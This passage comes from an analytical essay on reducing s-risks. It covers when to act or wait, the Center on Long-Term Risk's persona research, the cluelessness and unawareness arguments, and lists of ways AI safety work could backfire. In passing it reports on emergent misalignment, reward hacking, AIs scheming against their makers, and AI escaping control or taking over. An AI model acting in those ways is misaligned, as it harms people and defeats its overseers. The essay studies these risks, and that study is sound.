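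Real studies make mistakes. If a is the probability that the study gives the right answer, a charity that acts only on a favourable result expects to prevent

100 × [0.6a − 0.4(1 − a)] = 100a − 40

units. The opportunity may also disappear during the two years. If the chance of that is q, waiting is worth (1 − q)(100a − 40), and the charity should wait if this exceeds 20.

| Accuracy of the study | Units prevented by waiting, if the opportunity lasts | Waiting is better if q is below |
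|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 67% |
| 80% | 40 | 50% |
| 70% | 30 | 33% |
| 60% | 20 | 0% |

At 60% accuracy the study is worthless, because even an unfavourable result leaves the odds at fifty-fifty. Reversibility also matters. If the charity could withdraw a harmful project after doing only 10 units of damage, launching immediately would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56. Even a perfect study would then justify waiting only if q were below about 7%.

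The case for delay is therefore strong when mistakes are permanent, research is informative and the opportunity to act will last. The calculation also assumes that preparing does no harm itself.

### Strategic readiness

The Center on Long-Term Risk has tried to turn this reasoning into a research programme. Its *2025 Plans* uses "strategic readiness" to mean understanding when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks. Part of the work is "nearcasting", or working out how AI might develop if the decisive events came soon, in a world much like today's. Researchers also draw up scenarios and model what an intervention would do in each, to find out when it would be right to intervene.

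Surrogate goals, for example, are more likely to backfire if a company keeps retraining its negotiating AI than if one AI adopts such a goal early and makes every later decision itself. Someone deciding when to promote surrogate goals would therefore watch how much bargaining companies hand over to AI systems and how often they change those systems.

This work produced DiGiovanni's memo on outcome and implementation robustness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set out more practical plans for 2026. The organisation planned to identify the conditions in which people could safely put its research on AI personas and safe Pareto improvements into practice, analyse how these interventions could backfire, and monitor for real-world signs that it was time to act. It hoped to hire one researcher for the task.

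The later publications suggest that the effort is small. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) invited applicants to model how interventions fail, study how they interact with different paths of AI development, and recommend when and how to act. The Center expected to take at most one fellow in this area. Its report on the first half of 2026 did not list strategic readiness as a separate research stream.

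Neither the annual review nor the fellowship announcement names a development that would count as a signal to act. This weakens the publicly stated case for delay, because outsiders can't tell a well-timed delay from an indefinite one. When someone states the event they are waiting for, others can point out if they are wrong about it.

### Building people and reputation

The organisation planned to spend most of its research effort in 2025 on experiments that outsiders could easily understand and value. It reasoned that many promising technical interventions depend on AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community, so it needed expertise and relationships there before it needed a finished proposal. It considered studying how language models acquire personas, how they behave in long interactions with one another, and how to build AI assistants that can help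 with strategy research. It aimed to be known as a leader in one area relevant to s-risks by the end of the year.

The Center on Long-Term Risk chose to focus on personas. Its researchers had contributed to the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns to misbehave in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, starts to act maliciously in general. They then led work on inoculation prompting, where trainers explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it unprompted. The Center reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others followed up on the emergent misalignment finding, and that Anthropic found inoculation prompting effective against reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a training task to score well without doing what the trainers wanted.

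This record supports the claim that knowledge stays useful. The organisation studies malicious personas because an AI inclined to cruelty could cause suffering on purpose, but a company with no interest in s-risks also wants to prevent such personas. The record also gives some support to patience. In the first half of 2026 the same group published *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a caution about interpreting experiments on the technique. Anyone who had treated the early results as settled would have had to revise their advice within about a year.

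The organisation also pays researchers, through its *Research Affiliates Program*, to pursue their own ideas for reducing s-risks, including ones that need time to develop, with only light quarterly reviews. Its *Open Position* notice advertised for a part-time manager, at £44 an hour, to meet each affiliate about once a week, criticise drafts and introduce affiliates to useful people. The organisation expected the job to take 11 to 17 hours a week with four affiliates. Its *Work with us* page also lists grants and reading courses, including one on safe Pareto improvements.

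Capacity of this kind is easier to lose than the argument suggests, because skilled people who can turn to new problems can also leave or come to care more about other problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's executive director stepped down in January 2025. Its interim research director left in August to work on other priorities for the long-term future, although the Center said she intended to stay in touch with the s-risk community. The departures forced it to cut back on community building in the year when relationships were its main goal. It had planned to hire three researchers, but its annual review mentions only one new researcher, who came from the summer fellowship.

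### Broad risk factors

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding, the founders of the Center for Reducing Suffering (Sentientism, *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*), take a related approach by targeting conditions that would make many different s-risks more likely or more severe. These conditions are like risk factors in medicine. Smoking raises the chance of heart disease and several cancers, so a doctor can advise a patient to quit without predicting which disease the patient would otherwise get.

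The approach suits a field where, as Baumann suspects, the scenarios people have imagined may cover only a small fraction of the danger. Malevolent leaders are a risk factor because they might use any new technology for cruelty. Political polarisation makes it harder for people to agree on safeguards and easier for them to wish their opponents harm. War and arms races reward those who make terrible threats. If powerful people care little about outsiders such as foreigners, animals or digital minds, an industry can harm these groups on a vast scale with little resistance.

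Some of these factors also contribute to wars, human extinction or suffering that is already happening, so people who have never heard of s-risks may help to reduce these factors. The work can also do good even if the theory of s-risks turns out to be badly wrong. For example, a country still benefits from keeping a sadist out of power.

Baumann set out his recommendations in *Avoiding the Worst*, a November 2022 book aimed mainly at effective altruists who care about the long-term future. Rozas reports that Baumann endorses building a movement and its capacity to act later, and that he also considers better political institutions. For example, gradually replacing presidential systems with parliamentary ones could make conflict and instability less likely. Baumann gives more attention to moral advocacy because he expects the values of future people to be among the strongest influences on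 what happens to everyone else.

Baumann thinks that nobody can realistically halt technological progress, so he wants concern for others and work on AI safety to keep pace with it. He also wants to prevent new technology from causing political instability, since that could lead to arms races or give malevolent people a chance to seize it. He acknowledges that many other people will try to shape the future and may undo the effects of this work, but he replies that so few people work on s-risks that early efforts can still accomplish a lot.

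The same generality makes the approach hard to test. Researchers can measure whether polarisation has fallen, but they can't observe how much that changed the probability of an s-risk. Improving one factor can also worsen another. Campaigning for animals or digital minds, for example, could increase concern for outsiders but also deepen social divisions. Baumann warns that expanding the moral circle (the set of beings whose interests people take seriously) could backfire by encouraging conflict or by leading future people to adopt the wrong values. Rozas thinks such outcomes are much less plausible than ones in which a wider circle does a great deal of good.

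### Why cooperate with people who hold other values

People who put s-risks first are a small minority. Both of the main s-risk charities favour cooperating with people who have other priorities over trying to outmanoeuvre them. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it pursues its aim within "commonsensical value pluralism", which means giving weight to values other than its own.

A hypothetical dispute over space settlement shows the advantage of cooperation. One camp wants as many flourishing lives as possible. The other wants to avoid extreme suffering and would rather not settle space at all. An ambitious plan would create 1,000 units of flourishing, with a 2% chance of a suffering catastrophe. A cautious plan, in which independent inspectors visit every settlement, would create 990 units, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe.

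If the camps fight and each has an even chance of winning, the first camp expects 500 units of flourishing and the second expects a 1% chance of catastrophe. If they agree on the cautious plan, the first gets 990 units and the second cuts the risk to 0.5%. Both gain, even without counting the damage from the fight. The second camp also avoids giving the first a reason to threaten it or shut it out of later decisions.

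Cooperation also protects people from their own mistakes. A group that must win over others before acting will hear objections it had not considered, including from people who notice side effects the group would rather overlook. No member can go ahead with a drastic plan just because they are the most confident.

Cooperation may not protect those who stand to suffer, because they may have no part in the negotiations. If neither side cared about digital minds, they could agree to exempt laboratories that use digital minds from inspection, and both would consider the agreement a success. A lasting agreement would make the mistake harder to correct. Cooperation works best against s-risks that arise from conflict between the parties. It does little to prevent suffering that is a by-product none of them mind, unless someone also argues for those left out of the negotiations.

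### The cost of waiting

AI development could close off opportunities faster than researchers can learn how to use them. The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to a 2026 statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories add that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress.

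In the model above, suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the opportunity disappears. Over two years q is 36%, and waiting makes sense only if the study has more than a 71% chance of being right. If the annual chance is 40%, q rises to 64% and the study needs an almost 96% chance of being right, which few studies of unprecedented events could achieve.

Some opportunities may be available only to whoever commits first. In its agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers the possibility that agents have less reason to agree to such an improvement once one side has made commitments. If so, an AI that waits until it fully understands its options could lose the best ones. The agenda also lists excessive delay as one way its interventions could backfire, since warning an AI against hasty commitments might discourage it from making a useful one.

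The organisation responds by separating questions by urgency. It plans to collect scenarios in which early AI systems or their developers accidentally rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to turn them into a checklist that helps people avoid this with little effort. It would drop the checklist if most of the danger came from a general race to make commitments, which no checklist could stop. It hopes to leave less urgent theoretical questions to future AI research assistants. Rapid AI progress would shorten the time available but also provide more help, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

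The time available depends partly on policy. The statement that Clark reprinted asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI research. If governments could use such tools well, q would fall and the case for waiting would be stronger. Until they can, the people who favor waiting longest have the most reason to act quickly on the few choices that can't be postponed.

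### Could preparation backfire?

DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can tell whether preparation's own consequences are good on balance. This doubt is part of a wider argument about consequences that people have not thought of. He restated the argument in *Cluelessness* (2026), hoping to draw useful criticism.

He suspects that more wisdom or knowledge does not always make the future better by the standards of the person who promotes it. Up to a point, people use what they learn to avoid mistakes, but beyond that, those with other aims may gain more than everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of the future is 10k − k², where k is the amount of knowledge in circulation. At k = 3 the value is 21, and one more unit of knowledge raises it to 24. At k = 7 the value is also 21, but one more unit lowers it to 16. Someone who could see only how well things had gone so far could not tell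 whether spreading more knowledge would help.

DiGiovanni thinks history offers some support for this. Technological progress made people richer but also made factory farming possible. Efforts to build a movement around AI's dangers have drawn attention to how powerful AI could be, and research on biological threats can help people who want to create them. Research on personas may carry a similar risk, since a study of which training conditions make a model spiteful could help someone who wanted to train one.

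He also objects to the idea that gaining influence for good values must help them. Influence takes several forms, including access to advanced AI, sway over governments, ideas that spread easily, bargaining strength and protection from catastrophe, and increasing one can reduce another. For instance, if the United States won a race to build advanced AI, liberal democratic values might gain power, but the haste could also make the AI more likely to escape human control.

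Defenders of preparation can cite a thought experiment from Brian Tomasik. Someone in 1800 who wanted to do the most good could not have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons, but might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection and institutions that benefit everyone would help. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence. He argues that human welfare over the next two centuries depended mainly on economic and social forces acting on ordinary human beings, while the long-term future may depend on superintelligent AI and the settlement of space. He sees little reason to expect the same remedies to work in that future. Even the historical record looks worse if animals count, because stable and prosperous societies built factory farms.

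One reader shared DiGiovanni's doubts about work on AI safety but found it odd to apply them to promoting wisdom and cooperation, which the reader thought could do harm only if the world were strange. The reader could think of only a few ways this might happen, such as dangerous knowledge or cooperation that entrenched a bad outcome. DiGiovanni replied that an AI transition would be strange, and that the hoped-for benefits of promoting wisdom are so indirect that they may be no more likely than the harms. He admitted that his essays give little concrete detail about how promoting wisdom or cooperation would backfire. When the reader asked whether unpublished dangers would make his case more convincing, he said the case did not depend on any.

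That reply also addresses Rozas, who compares how plausible the good and bad outcomes are. If the intended benefit of a campaign has a 2-in-10,000 chance and an equally large harm has a 1-in-10,000 chance, the campaign is worthwhile. But nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish those figures from the reverse.

The objection is most persuasive against broad campaigns, because they teach both careful and reckless people. Someone who saves money, makes a few trusted contacts and shares research selectively gives others much less to misuse. DiGiovanni thinks even this can go wrong. Other donors might copy the saver and fail to fund something urgent, or a researcher's early ideas might lead later work towards a worse plan. People also cannot count on their successors to repair the damage, since some of it may be permanent and the successors may have different values.

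These harms are possible, but DiGiovanni does not show that they are as likely as the benefits of knowing more. He claims that the two can't be compared precisely enough to recommend a choice. Accepting that claim gives no reason to act now instead, because the effects of changing how AI systems bargain seem at least as hard to judge as the effects of training a few researchers and saving some money.

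## The case that nobody can tell whether an intervention helps

DiGiovanni's doubts extend well beyond preparation. He thinks impartial concern for everyone our actions might affect does not justify preferring any action to any other. He recommends suspending judgement about whether work on s-risks helps, harms, or has good and bad effects that cancel out.

### From cluelessness to unawareness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves set out the problem in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*. Some ignorance about the future is harmless. A driver who stops to let someone cross the road may change when two people get home that evening, and therefore which child they conceive and what that child's descendants do. But the driver has no more reason to expect bad long-term effects from stopping than from driving on. In a harder case, which Greaves called complex cluelessness, a person has some reason to expect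 the unforeseeable effects of one action to be systematically better than those of another, some reason to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.

In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued that this threatens many of the cause rankings that effective altruists have proposed. One of his examples compares a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets, with one to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets save lives, but a larger population might speed up economic progress or use up natural resources.

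Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, put illustrative numbers on this choice. A net is worth 10 units to the child it saves, and a wish is worth 1 unit to the child who gets it. The future is worth 50 units if resources last and −100 if they run out. With a Make-A-Wish donation, the chance that they run out is 30%, so the expected value is

1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6

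The evidence on a malaria donation supports any chance from 30% to 80%. The donation is worth 15 at 30% and −60 at 80%. Mogensen combines imprecise probabilities like these with the maximality rule, under which an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every probability in the set. Neither donation is better than the other on every probability, so both are permissible. Most people find this hard to believe when the choice is between saving a child's life and paying for a treat.

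Mogensen's donor knows what to be unsure about. In a sequence of essays published in 2025, DiGiovanni added the problem of unawareness, which is that people have not thought of some consequences at all and understand others only coarsely. For example, someone who had never heard of misaligned AI might want to build superintelligence as fast as possible to protect humanity from other dangers. More careful probability estimates would not correct this mistake, because the person would still leave out the most important risk.

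### The three premises

In his 2026 restatement, DiGiovanni divides the argument into three premises:

1. **Normative:** To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves would give it the higher expected value. This idealised self has the same evidence but can think through every possible consequence. It is not enough that the action seems sensible or follows a good rule of thumb.
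2. **Conceptual:** If someone's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no basis for expecting their idealised self to rank the action higher, lower or level. They should not invent an exact expected value, and they should not always force themselves to make a best guess either.
3. **Empirical:** For any two actions open to us, our understanding of their total consequences is that coarse.

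He finds the first premise and the rejection of best guesses the least explored parts, and expects criticism there to be the most useful.

The method behind the second premise is in the third essay of the sequence, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025). DiGiovanni starts with the broad scenarios a person can think of and adds a catch-all for everything else. One such scenario is "A misaligned AI takes over", which covers futures in which the AI keeps everything and others in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. Suppose the first kind of future is worth nothing and the second is worth 10 units. Someone who gives the second a weight of 20% values the scenario at 2, and someone who gives it 80% values the scenario at 8. If no evidence favours either weighting, both stay in the set of weightings to consider. One strategy is better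 than another only if it has the higher expected value under every weighting in that set.

### A range that includes zero

A hypothetical project might have a 1–5% chance of averting 100 units of suffering and a 0.5–3% chance of causing 150. If the evidence allows any combination of these probabilities, we can't tell whether the project would reduce suffering in expectation.

| | Chance of averting 100 | Chance of causing 150 | Expected value |
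|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable | 1% | 3% | 1 − 4.5 = −3.5 |
| Midpoints | 3% | 1.75% | 3 − 2.625 = +0.375 |
| Most favourable | 5% | 0.5% | 5 − 0.75 = +4.25 |

A donor who acts on the midpoint funds the project. Donors have to decide either way, and the midpoint takes account of the whole range rather than only the most pessimistic figure. Small gains also add up, since a hundred projects like this one would avert 37.5 units if the midpoints are right on average.

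People who hold imprecise probabilities reply that the midpoint depends on where the range ends, which the evidence does not settle. If the greatest plausible chance of harm is 4% instead of 3%, the midpoint becomes −0.375. Hardly anyone could defend 3% over 4% for an event without precedent, yet that choice determines whether the donor pays. They therefore call the sign indeterminate, and say that more thought about the same evidence would not reveal a correct figure within the range.

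An indeterminate sign is also different from an exact tie. If the project's expected value were exactly zero, adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 unit would make it worth funding. Here, the same benefit shifts the range of expected values to between −2.5 and +5.25, which still includes zero. The benefit would have to exceed 3.5 units for the project's expected value to be positive under every admissible probability.

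The maximality rule has awkward results of its own. Suppose a second project is certain to avert 1 unit. It is better than doing nothing, but the rule can't rank it against the first project, because 1 lies inside the first project's range. So the rule gives a donor no reason to prefer the second project, even if the donor knows that it helps and has no idea whether the first does. DiGiovanni accepts this result and suggests that asking whether an intervention is positive may be the wrong question.

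Magnus Vinding of the Center for Reducing Suffering objects that the rule lets outliers decide. If a thousand probability distributions favour a project and someone adds one that does not, the verdict changes from "better" to "can't say". His essay making this case shared second place among 76 entries in a competition that the Effective Altruism Forum held in August 2026 for critiques of the unawareness argument (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). One of his proposals is to measure the degree of support for one option over another by dividing the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by half the sum of their widths. Comparing the invented project with doing nothing gives 0.375 ÷ 3.875, or about 0.1, where a score of 1 would mean that the low end of the project's range had just reached zero. That is faint support, which seems a fair description of the evidence.

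Jesse Clifton, one of the judges and a co-author of the bracketing paper, liked the idea of graded support but thought real ranges have edges too fuzzy for the formula. The invented project supports his objection, since raising the greatest chance of harm from 3% to 4% moves the score from about +0.10 to −0.08. A graded score removes the sudden drop in the verdict, but its sign still depends on a figure nobody can defend.

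DiGiovanni tries the same exercise on AI control, which means keeping an AI from doing serious damage even if its goals are hostile. He sorts the future into four outcomes, including one in which rogue AI locks in its values and another in which fairly benevolent humans do. In one version, control work makes the rogue outcome 0.2 percentage points less likely and the benevolent one 0.2 points more likely. If these are worth 0.1 and 0.6, the work gains

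0.002 × 0.6 − 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0010

In another version, the rogue outcome becomes less likely by the same amount, but only 0.04 points go to the benevolent outcome. The other 0.16 go to the catch-all, which includes catastrophic wars and here has a value of −0.2. The work then loses about 0.0003. Other pairs of estimates reverse the sign by making control work raise the chance of rogue AI, or by changing how a human future compares with an AI one. DiGiovanni says that he pulled the numbers "out of thin air", and he argues that nobody has grounds for narrower estimates.

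Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill disagree with him about how wide the range is. In a 2021 paper they accepted imprecision for the sake of argument but denied that any reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save as few as 0.001 lives per $100. If they are right, every figure in the range is well above zero and imprecision makes no practical difference. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how easily such work can backfire. Judging between these views requires examining how it could backfire.

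### How work on AI safety can backfire

Work on s-risks is too small to have much of a track record, so most of the examples come from AI safety. In *Quotes*, DiGiovanni collected several that well-known people in that field had recently described.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave examples of how AI safety work could backfire in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Suppose a team finds a promising way to detect whether an AI is scheming against its makers. Companies get excited and adopt it, the method fails, and they never try the approach that would have worked. Or the method works moderately well and convinces people that the problem is closer to being solved than it is. Karnofsky also worries about the wrong humans taking control, and notes that guarding against them can make it harder to guard against AI, and vice versa.

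He is sceptical of keeping options open in politics as well. A new government power might look like a harmless precaution, but its supporters don't know who will hold office when someone uses it. Technical researchers can't avoid the problem by staying out of politics, because their results influence which policies seem feasible. Even an excellent researcher might annoy an important person and turn them against the cause. Karnofsky thinks this problem is unusually bad in AI. Some people want to spend less on global health, but nearly every aim in AI has a coalition working for its opposite.

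Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described a similar conflict in November 2025. If only two companies lead in AI, it is easier for them to coordinate and for governments to regulate them, so a race is less likely to end in disaster. But a few people then control an extremely powerful technology, and historically that has gone badly for everyone else.

Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. People that far apart can agree on what a policy does and still disagree about whether it makes the world safer. Suppose a policy halves this chance but adds one percentage point to the risk of an equally bad tyranny. Someone who starts at 1 in 2 expects it to cut the total risk by 24 points, while someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 expects it to raise the total by 0.95 points.

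The computer scientist Wei Dai distinguishes legible safety problems, which company leaders and officials can understand, from illegible ones, which they can't or won't notice. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a legible problem remains open. Solving it brings the release forward, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little good, or even do harm.

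Elias Schmied (2026) put together a longer inventory in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*. Besides false reassurance and the dangers of centralising power, it includes the following:

- Bad regulation could make things worse, and some policies could increase the risk of war between great powers. Dispersing power instead of centralising it would make misuse easier.
- Activists could polarise the public against their own cause.
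- Many safety measures make human takeover more likely relative to AI takeover, and human takeover might be worse.
- An AI that behaves like a human character might come to resent the people who control it.
- Future AIs may matter morally, in which case strict control over them could itself create an s-risk.
- A movement that grows and becomes more professional could lose some of its integrity and clear thinking.
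- Safety research, and the talent and money it attracts, could speed up AI development.

The last item has the most historical support. Schmied writes that activity around AI safety contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People disagree about whether this left the world worse off. The list gives plausible mechanisms for the other items but no measurements.

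Neither Schmied nor Karnofsky concludes that people should stop. Schmied puts the chance that AI safety has done more good than harm so far at perhaps 60%, and says new arguments could easily change his mind. Karnofsky thinks the odds for any such work are "worse than 51/49", though he is excited to work in the field. Both act, or at least judge, on something like a middle estimate.

### From known backfires to undiscovered ones

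A planner could try to deal with each item on such a list, but DiGiovanni argues that the list is also evidence that other considerations are missing from it. People who try to improve the long-term future have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions, and some of these revealed new scales of impact, such as the settlement of space. Nothing suggests that these discoveries have ended, so considerations not yet discovered could reverse today's conclusions too.

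He does not assume that the undiscovered effects are mostly bad. People may notice the reasons that fit their own inclination to act or to be cautious, and everyone hears only the ideas that circulate in their own community.

Suppose a team has thought of eight ways its project could help and four ways it could harm, all of equal weight. If these are 40% of the benefits and 40% of the harms, the full totals are 20 benefits and 10 harms, and the project looks good. If they are 40% of the benefits but only 20% of the harms, the totals are 20 and 20. If they are 20% of the benefits and 40% of the harms, the totals are 40 and 10. To tell which case applies, the team would have to know what share of the benefits and harms it has missed.

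Finer categories don't solve this. The team might sort futures by how hard it is to align AI, how fast AI develops and how many companies lead. But ten features with two possible values each give 1,024 combinations, and each combination still includes both good and bad futures. A person can consider only a few features and will miss some possibilities in every category.

The record supports a weaker version of this argument better than the full one. Schmied notes that people had known in principle about everything on his list for several years, and DiGiovanni says much the same about nearly all the mechanisms he collected. If new backfires were turning up every few months, it would be reasonable to expect many more. A list that has barely grown suggests either that people have found most of the important ones or that they keep searching in the same places. Schmied is unsure which, because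 there are so many possible considerations. Still, the slow growth makes AI safety look less mysterious than the general argument implies, at least for harms that would show up in the next few years.

### Acting on the best guess

Gregory Lewis, a critic of imprecise probabilities, points out that forecasters can beat chance on difficult geopolitical questions. He thinks the same kind of judgement should give slightly useful guesses about which actions are better. If so, a person can always act on their best guess, even a poor one.

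DiGiovanni treats the forecasting record as weak evidence. Forecasters mostly answer questions about familiar institutions and soon find out whether they were right, but nobody has scored a forecast about a civilisation with superintelligent AI. A person would have to weigh the forecasters' record against biases in which possibilities the person has thought of, and against explicit models whose results conflict. They would also have to weigh any intuition about how to do this, since that intuition is only more evidence.

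Lewis and the researcher Carl Shulman also claim that people who use exact probabilities make better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni asks how one would measure "better". Counting successes in past decisions helps only if the present decision resembles them, and that resemblance is disputed for decisions about the far future.

Best guesses are easier to defend for some steps than for others. A forecaster could estimate whether an AI company will adopt a proposed training method and later check the answer. But no forecaster has a track record on questions like whether adopting it would reduce extreme suffering centuries from now. DiGiovanni says that people who accept best guesses for every step should count the strange considerations as well as the ordinary ones, then look for the option that still seems best.

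The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell would start from the premise that some actions are obviously better than others, so an argument that denies this must contain a mistake, even if nobody can find it. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can simply see that an action has better total consequences, the way one might see that cruelty is wrong. The total is the sum of an enormous number of effects, and confidence in it is justified only if there is some justification for confidence in the parts.

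### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

MacAskill suggests that people who can't tell whether unknown effects will be good or bad should treat them as cancelling out, and base their decision on the effects they can estimate. This works for the driver at the crossing. DiGiovanni argues that it fails when there are reasons on both sides, because any balance disappears as soon as someone makes a discovery.

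Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds realises that the campaign might help a hostile AI win human sympathy. The discovery gives the campaigner some reason to expect more unpleasant surprises, because one has just appeared, and some reason to expect fewer, because there is now one fewer left to find. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these two reasons were equally strong.

Robi Rahman, a reader, called this good news because people can correct for the error if discoveries contain information about its direction. DiGiovanni replied that the information points in several directions, with no clear overall result. This is different from having no information, a situation that might have justified treating the possibilities alike.

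### Inaction is also a choice

Refusing to act also affects the future, and its consequences are no easier to foresee than those of acting. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, compares this to a game in which a person is forced at gunpoint to name an exact minute. Being so precise is uncomfortable, but the sensible thing is to pick the best minute one can. On this view, choosing reveals a preference, so no two options are really incomparable.

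DiGiovanni agrees that people have to choose, but denies that this gives them an impartial reason to choose one option over the other. He also doesn't treat inaction as the safe default. His argument supports leaving the s-risk field no more than it supports staying, so a researcher who left would need some other justification. He thinks people can decide on other grounds, such as honesty, compassion or loyalty to those close to them.

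A related objection is that people who find options incomparable can lose value for nothing. Suppose a donor can't rank a $100 grant to one project against a grant to another. Her values permit her to exchange the first grant for the second, and they may also permit her to exchange the second for a $99 grant to the first project. She would then have her original grant minus a dollar. DiGiovanni replies that this assumes she must ignore her earlier options at each step. If she may take into account that she once had $100 for the first project, she can refuse the last exchange.

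Elliott Thornley won the competition by arguing that impartial altruists can have reason to prefer some options even if their probabilities are imprecise. Suppose only two estimates of the future are reasonable. Project A is worth 10 on the first and nothing on the second, project B is worth nothing on the first and 10 on the second, and project C is worth 4 on both. No project is better than another on both estimates. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 5 on each estimate, which is better than C. An impartial altruist therefore has reason to prefer the coin toss to C, so the claim that no preference is ever justified must be false.

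Aldred and Tremlett report that Clifton called the argument neat but doubted that anyone could identify projects like C in practice, or that people with imprecise probabilities must prefer the coin toss. He also thought that being best on a single estimate is weak support. Staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one estimate and terrible on another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. All three have defended some form of cluelessness in print, so their verdict is better evidence of how the debate stands among its defenders than of who is right.

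### Does the argument prove too much?

Nobody can list every consequence of taking a job or treating a headache, but people are not clueless about such choices. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asks why this unawareness should prevent judgements about the whole future when it doesn't prevent everyday ones.

DiGiovanni answers that missing details matter if filling them in in different reasonable ways would change the verdict. Someone with a headache knows roughly how painkillers work and has taken them before, so unknown effects rarely change whether the pill helps the headache. People who try to improve the whole future have neither a good understanding of the mechanisms nor a history of success.

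This test is reasonable, but its boundary is not sharp. Preventing an AI company from making a specific training mistake next year falls somewhere between the headache and the whole future. Someone who cares only about the next decade could defend a view about whether it helps, but DiGiovanni's argument concerns people who count everything that follows, as suffering-focused altruists usually do. He says his conclusion does not depend on which impartial values someone holds, so giving more weight to suffering changes the figures to be estimated but does not make them easier to estimate.

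West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats much of unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. A person may know all the relevant facts but not have worked out what they imply. In his model, people can estimate how much they have left to work out, and keep thinking until the risk of having missed something is acceptably small. The model fits a chess player, who can see the whole board. It is less clear that it fits someone predicting what superintelligent AI will do, because many of the relevant facts are not yet available to anyone.

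### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Many people have the intuition that the donor should buy the bed nets, because the child's life certainly matters and nobody can predict the effects on distant generations. Kollin and colleagues turn this intuition into a theory called bracketing, under which people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest.

In the donation example, the nets are better for the child they save, and the wish is better for the child who receives it. Nobody can tell which donation is better for future generations. Bracketing sets future generations aside and compares the nets' 10 units with the wish's 1, so it favors the nets. It is a different view of what an altruist ought to do when nobody can tell which donation is better overall, not a way of estimating the total.

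The bottom-up version, one of two, sets aside each individual for whom the better option is unclear. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit for certain and gives 10 to either Ben or Cath, with unknown odds. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cath would not have gained from A. It is unclear which option is better for Ben or for Cath, so only Ann counts and this version favors A, even though B always produces 20 units in total and A always produces 11.

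To avoid this result, Kollin and colleagues favour a top-down version, which looks for the largest groups for whom the better option is clear. Here that group is all three people, so this version favours B. One of the essays that shared second place in the competition defends the bottom-up version, arguing that reasons to help come from individuals and that only Ann has a definite complaint.

The main difficulty is deciding how to divide up the consequences. Clifton (2025), in *Bracketing cluelessness*, considers a campaign to reduce meat eating. It spares farmed animals, but it may leave more habitat for wild animals, whose lives may be mostly suffering. Suppose someone can judge the effect on each group but not on both together. The effect on farmed animals favours the campaign and the effect on wild animals counts against it, so bracketing gives no advice. Clifton thinks dividing the world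 into regions of space and time instead of individuals would yield more definite answers, but the regions themselves, unlike the beings in them, don't matter morally.

Bracketing can also rank three options in a circle. Suppose one person gains 1 unit from A compared with B, and 1 from B compared with C. A second person gains between 8 and 10 from C compared with A, while the other two comparisons are unclear for that person and for the pair together. Bracketing sets the second person aside in those two comparisons, so A beats B and B beats C. It sets nobody aside when comparing A with C, and C beats A by 6 to 8 units in total. Kollin and colleagues argue that people can still choose sensibly among such options, and they describe a way of making a series of choices without needlessly losing value. Clifton does not think this settles the matter, partly because it gives no guidance on when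 to gather information that could change what people set aside.

Even a successful theory of bracketing would be awkward for people who put s-risks first. Kollin and colleagues conclude that it favours work with near-term benefits, because cluelessness is worst about the far future. Bracketing would set aside the potential victims of an s-risk, and a donor who wanted to reduce suffering might do better to improve conditions on today's farms. DiGiovanni doubts that the best-motivated versions would support even the bed nets. Saving a child's life today will be good for some people in the distant future and bad for others, and a theory based on effects on individuals has to count those effects too.

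## Whether publicity encourages threats

Human extortion provides some evidence about whether publicity encourages threats, which is a narrower question than whether an action improves the whole future. People who say publicly which outcomes they most want to prevent may show an extortionist what to threaten. But nobody will prepare for this danger if it is never discussed.

### What publicity can change

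Publicity can change four things:

- Someone who had never considered making a threat may get the idea.
- Would-be threateners may learn what a target cares about and choose a more severe threat.
- They may come to think the target more likely to pay.
- Targets may prepare to refuse.

Preparing to refuse demands reduces threats if threateners hear about it and believe it. The other changes can make threats more common or more severe.

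In the earlier button example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and loses $500 if she has to carry out her threat, so she profits only if he pays more than a third of the time. If she puts the chance at 0.3, a threat is worth

0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 500 = −50

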